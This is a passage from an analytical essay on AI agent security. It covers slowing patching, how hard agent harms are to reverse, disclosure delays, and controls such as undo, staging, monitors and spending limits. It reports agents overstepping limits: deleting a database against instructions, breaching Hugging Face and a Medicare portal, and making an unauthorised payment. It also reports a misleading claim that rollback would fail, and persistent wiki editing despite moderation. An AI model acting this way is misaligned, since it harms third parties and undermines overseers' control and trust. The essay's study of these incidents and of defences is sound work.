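The last two rows suggest that patching slowed because the number of flaws organisations needed to fix rose by nearly half, while the number they fixed stayed about the same. Fixing 38% of 11 flaws means fixing about four, and so does fixing 26% of 16. This is only a rough estimate, because it multiplies a median by an overall share.

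The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* interprets the figures in much the same way, saying that the number of reported flaws is growing while the capacity to repair them is stagnant. It adds that some programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws have closed because of the backlog. If AI mainly helps people find flaws, it could make the backlog worse.

Attackers are also getting faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw was 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus 7 days for 2025, so on average attacks began a week before the patch. An organisation that patched within 43 days would usually have been in time when the average was 63 days, but at minus 7 even immediate patching would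 often be too late. These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, so they don't describe the typical flaw.

Verizon says that attackers' use of AI has shortened the time defenders have from months to hours. Its figures can't separate AI's effect from other causes, and they cover a year that ended in October 2025, before the release of the strongest current models. Those models could since have shifted the balance toward either attackers or defenders.

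Patching time also differs from *L*. It measures the weeks organisations take to apply an existing repair, whereas *L* measures the years a whole kind of control takes to spread. But many controls are deployed by the same overworked staff who apply patches, so slower patching is a reason to doubt that *L* is falling.

### Steps that still move at human speed

Schneier is more sure that AI can find flaws than that it can repair them, because a repair needs wider testing and a better understanding of the whole system. Large organisations test updates before installing them, since a faulty one could stop their work. AI might shorten this testing by trying patches on a copy of the system. But some older devices can't be patched at all, and nobody is responsible for updating many others.

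Other delays have little to do with programming. Schneier expects that licence agreements will have to change, and somebody will have to be liable for any damage a patch causes, before customers can routinely patch a supplier's product themselves. Standards bodies consult their members, companies buy on yearly budgets, and legislators take longer still. MCP's flawed registration method, for example, will last at least 28 months in all, longer than the 18-month lag that would keep the peak at 50% if *T* were three years.

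The lag may therefore shrink unevenly. AI could better protect new software within months, while the many organisations with older systems improve no faster than before. Attackers could also use prompt injection to manipulate the AI systems that are supposed to find and repair the flaws, an unknown that Schneier calls "a biggie".

### Which data would show that the lag is falling?

A smaller unprotected share wouldn't be enough to show that the lag had shortened, because slower adoption also reduces that share. With the lag *L* fixed at three years, the peak share is 80% when the adoption time *T* is three years and 29% when it is 11.

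The lag, *L*, is the time between adoption reaching a given level and coverage reaching the same level. Measuring it requires an adoption series and a coverage series that count the same kind of use. Suppose agents handled 20% of some kind of work in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and sandboxes covered 20% of that work in 2028 and 50% in 2030. The lag would have grown from two years to three, even though coverage rose throughout.

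For agents, the easiest place to start measuring the lag is authentication on remote MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues have already counted servers with and without it. If they repeated the scan every year with the same method, weighted servers by use and checked whether the authentication was sound, they could find out when sound authentication covered most server use. They could also record how long it takes half of the servers to drop the registration method that MCP deprecated in July 2026.

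Verizon's next reports will offer an indirect check on whether AI is helping defenders to install protection as well as to invent it. It would be good evidence if, for several years, organisations beat their earlier record by patching in fewer than 32 days and completely fixing more than 38% of the listed flaws, without having fewer flaws to fix.

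## What changes when failures are harder to reverse?

People secured earlier platforms largely by learning from breaches. Amazon released its safer metadata service about four months after the Capital One breach became public, and Google began its monthly Android bulletins the month after researchers disclosed Stagefright. Learning this way is acceptable only if most victims can recover. If AI agents do damage that nobody can repair, a five-year security lag does more harm than it used to, even if the unprotected share of use is no larger.

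### What it takes to undo a harm

How hard a failure is to reverse depends largely on who has to help. A company can restore its own database by itself, but it needs a bank's help to recover a payment, and it cannot make someone who has read a leaked medical record forget it.

| Harm | What undoing it takes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or altered data | A backup from before the error | Loss of anything people added after the backup |
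| Mistaken payment | Help from a bank or from the recipient | Money the recipient has already spent |
| Message sent in error | Deleting it before anyone reads it | Whatever readers learned or did because of it |
| Disclosed data | Impossible, though owners can replace passwords and keys | Names, medical histories and other facts that nobody can change |
| Damage to another organisation's systems | An investigation and repairs by that organisation | Its costs, and doubt about what it missed |

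Similar actions can be easy or hard to reverse. A card company can often return a mistaken payment, but nobody can cancel a completed cryptocurrency payment, so the money comes back only if the recipient sends it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 a model OpenAI was testing made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September. It could compensate the wallet's owner, but it would then bear the loss itself.

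Harm can also become permanent over time. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can restore a corrupted file if it notices the damage after 20 days, but perhaps not after 40.

### Are agents worse than older software?

Leaked data was never recoverable on any platform. The 106 million people affected by the Capital One breach can't make their details private again, and an agent that leaks data does the same kind of harm. Automated systems were also causing damage quickly before agents existed. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital, a US brokerage, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

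Knight's software could only trade shares, though. An agent may have permission to read files, send email and pay bills, so one mistake can cause several kinds of harm. Zhang and Colby report that agents are getting access to companies' documents, source code and production systems.

Agents also act faster than people can check them. If an agent takes a step every five seconds and its supervisor checks it every ten minutes, the agent takes 120 steps between checks, and many of those steps may build on an early mistake. An agent that can only read and summarise documents poses much less of this risk than one that can change them.

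### What agents have damaged so far

In July 2025 Replit's agent, which writes and runs software for users, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. He tried anyway and recovered the data, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY.

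Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, according to The Stack. The damage was therefore reversible, and the greater danger was that Lemkin would believe the agent and give up on recovering the data. Users should check what they can recover without relying on the agent that caused the loss.

Vanlightly's essay on what happens after AI goes wrong describes a second case from the same month, in which Google's programming agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. It tried to move them to a folder that didn't exist, so each file overwrote the one before. Only a separate copy of the files can reverse a loss like that.

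Some agents have harmed organisations that had no part in deploying them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

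Hugging Face then asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and a full record of what the agents had done. The $100 million is not an estimate of the damage. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

An OpenAI agent had also entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything.

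By mid-October OpenAI had publicly reported 19 incidents, including the cryptocurrency payment. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also put one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. The user can replace the key but can't know who copied it before then.

So most of the known damage could be repaired, except for the disclosures. That is weak evidence about agents in general, because OpenAI chose what to publish and other developers may have had incidents that nobody knows about.

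### How long did disclosure take?

People can learn from a failure only after somebody notices it and tells others. The Medicare breach shows where the time went.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | By 12 August | At most 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the responsible agency | 10 September | 83 |
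| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | About 92 |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to send its warning (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government took nine days to pass the news from the agency to his office. OpenAI had sent the warning to an address for public tip-offs.

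The Hugging Face breach became public much sooner because the victim detected it. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement on 21 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Outside researchers later found 12 more websites that the agents had reached.

OpenAI attributed some of the difference in timing to how it classified events. SiliconANGLE reports that the company handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident but treated its agents' editing of a public wiki as a research matter. Repairs may not last while an agent is still running. The agents began editing the wiki on 24 May, and when a moderator started deleting their pages in June, backup pages appeared. The editing stopped only on 22 June.

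Discovery can be slow without agents too. Capital One took almost four months to learn of its breach. But a bank has to spot an intruder's activity among its customers', whereas OpenAI ran these agents itself and kept records of what they did. Good records do speed up an investigation once it starts. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

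Legal deadlines may shorten only part of the delay. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report other serious harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, this period starts when the developer learns of the incident, and reports go to the authorities, not the public. The deadline therefore doesn't cover the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach.

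Near misses let people learn from failures that cause little or no harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. It also treats what happens after a report as part of a reporting system's design. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers both report incidents and keep records for investigators.

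Near misses help only if someone acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop, and the breach followed in July. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a formal process for such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with its first six reports.

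### When waiting a year pays

If learning from failures has become more harmful, it may be better to learn first and deploy later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area while its value is uncertain. A preserved area can still be developed later, but development can't be undone. Keeping the choice open therefore has value in itself if better information may arrive, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this quasi-option value.

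The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to let an agent manage its customer records for the next two years. A sound agent would save $100,000 a year, but the agent has a 20% chance of having a hidden flaw. A flawed agent would save nothing and ruin the records in its first year, and the company would then switch it off. The company could repair the damage for $50,000 if it had good backups, but would otherwise lose $600,000 permanently.

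If the company deploys the agent now, its expected gain is

with backups: 0.8 × $200,000 − 0.2 × $50,000 = $150,000

without backups: 0.8 × $200,000 − 0.2 × $600,000 = $40,000

If it waits a year and learns in that time whether the agent is flawed, it deploys the agent for the remaining year only if the agent is sound. Its expected gain is then 0.8 × $100,000 = $80,000, with or without backups.

So the company should deploy now if it has backups and wait if it doesn't. Deploying without backups still has a positive expected gain, so checking only whether the benefits exceed the costs would wrongly favor deploying now. Waiting becomes the better choice once the possible loss exceeds $400,000.

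The company may also count only its own losses. If a failure would permanently cost $600,000 but outsiders would bear $550,000 of that, the company would count a loss of only $50,000, the same as with backups, and would deploy at once. Hugging Face was in the same position as these outsiders.

### When waiting teaches nothing

In the example, waiting also gives up $80,000 in expected savings from the first year. It helps only if someone finds the flaw during that year. People often discover flaws by using a system, so if every company waits for the others, the flaw may go unnoticed.

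A company without backups would then face the same risk a year later, with only one year of savings left to gain. It would expect to lose $40,000 (0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $600,000 = −$40,000), so it would never deploy the agent. It would do better to deploy now, for an expected gain of $40,000.

A small trial avoids much of this problem. Suppose the company gives the agent 5% of the records in the first year and learns from the trial whether the agent is flawed. The savings and any damage that year would be 5% of what they would be if the agent had all the records. The table compares the expected gains.

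| Choice | Recoverable loss | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully now | $150,000 | $40,000 |
| Wait a year and learn whether the agent is flawed | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | $70,000 | $0 |
| Try it on 5% of the records first | $83,500 | $78,000 |

When losses are permanent, the trial is worth nearly as much as learning the same thing without any losses. But a trial that small could miss a rare flaw, and the calculation assumes that the damage stays within the 5%. It may not, since the agents that breached Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, according to Forlini.

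### Making more actions reversible

In the example, backups raise the value of the company's best choice from $80,000 to $150,000 because they let it deploy immediately. Most of the technology for undoing failures is older than agents. For example, databases have supported rollback since the 1970s. But no one has counted how many agents it covers, which is also true of most other controls for agents.

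Staging means letting the agent work on a copy, so that its changes reach the live system only after a check. Within days of its agent deleting Lemkin's data, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback and announced a mode in which users can plan changes with the agent before it makes any.

Restoring a snapshot returns a system to an earlier state, but it also erases good work done since then. If an agent corrupts ten records at nine o'clock and staff enter 300 orders before anyone notices at noon, restoring a snapshot from just before nine repairs the records but erases the orders. Undoing only the agent's changes would keep the orders, but it requires a log of each change and gets harder if the orders depend on the corrupted records.

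Researchers have built undo systems specifically for agents. In *GoEX* (2024), Patil and colleagues argue that people can often judge an action more easily after seeing its result than before. Their software therefore lets people undo an agent's actions, and it limits the damage the agent can do when undo isn't possible. It might reverse a chat message by deleting it, but that doesn't help if somebody has already read the message.

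Chen, Pan and colleagues tested undo more directly in *STRATUS* (2025), a group of agents that repair faults in cloud software. If a repair makes matters worse, the system restores the earlier state and tries again. Its success rate on two sets of test faults was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents. The comparison covers the whole system, so undo may not account for all the improvement. The tests also involved changes inside a cloud the agents controlled, not payments or messages to outsiders.

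Commercial undo features have similar limits. Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code in September 2025 to let users restore their files to an earlier state. According to its documentation, checkpoints did not cover files changed by commands the agent ran in the operating system, so a user who relied on them alone could lose a folder that the agent deleted with such a command.

### When undo isn't possible

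Delaying an action gives people time to stop it before it becomes irreversible. Gmail's "undo send", for example, holds each message for up to 30 seconds. A company could hold an agent's payments to new recipients for a day, though this helps only if somebody checks the payments in that time.

An automatic monitor could do some of the checking. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that separately reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. The agent doesn't wait for the review, so a payment might go out before the monitor flags it. Holding payments for longer than the review takes would prevent this. OpenAI cautions that the monitor can miss problems and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

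Spending limits cap losses but don't reverse them. An agent limited to $200 a day could waste at most $10,800 in 54 days, the longest OpenAI could have taken to document the Medicare breach. A company could similarly cap the number of customer records an agent may read each day, but it couldn't undo the disclosure of even one record.

Human approval is the most flexible of these controls and the easiest to overuse. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, a person would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes a day approving all of them. If only eight are irreversible, approving just those would take four minutes.

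Whether an action belongs on that short list can depend on what else the agent is allowed to do. A deleted file can be restored unless the agent also deletes the backup, so the agent's account should have no rights over the backups.
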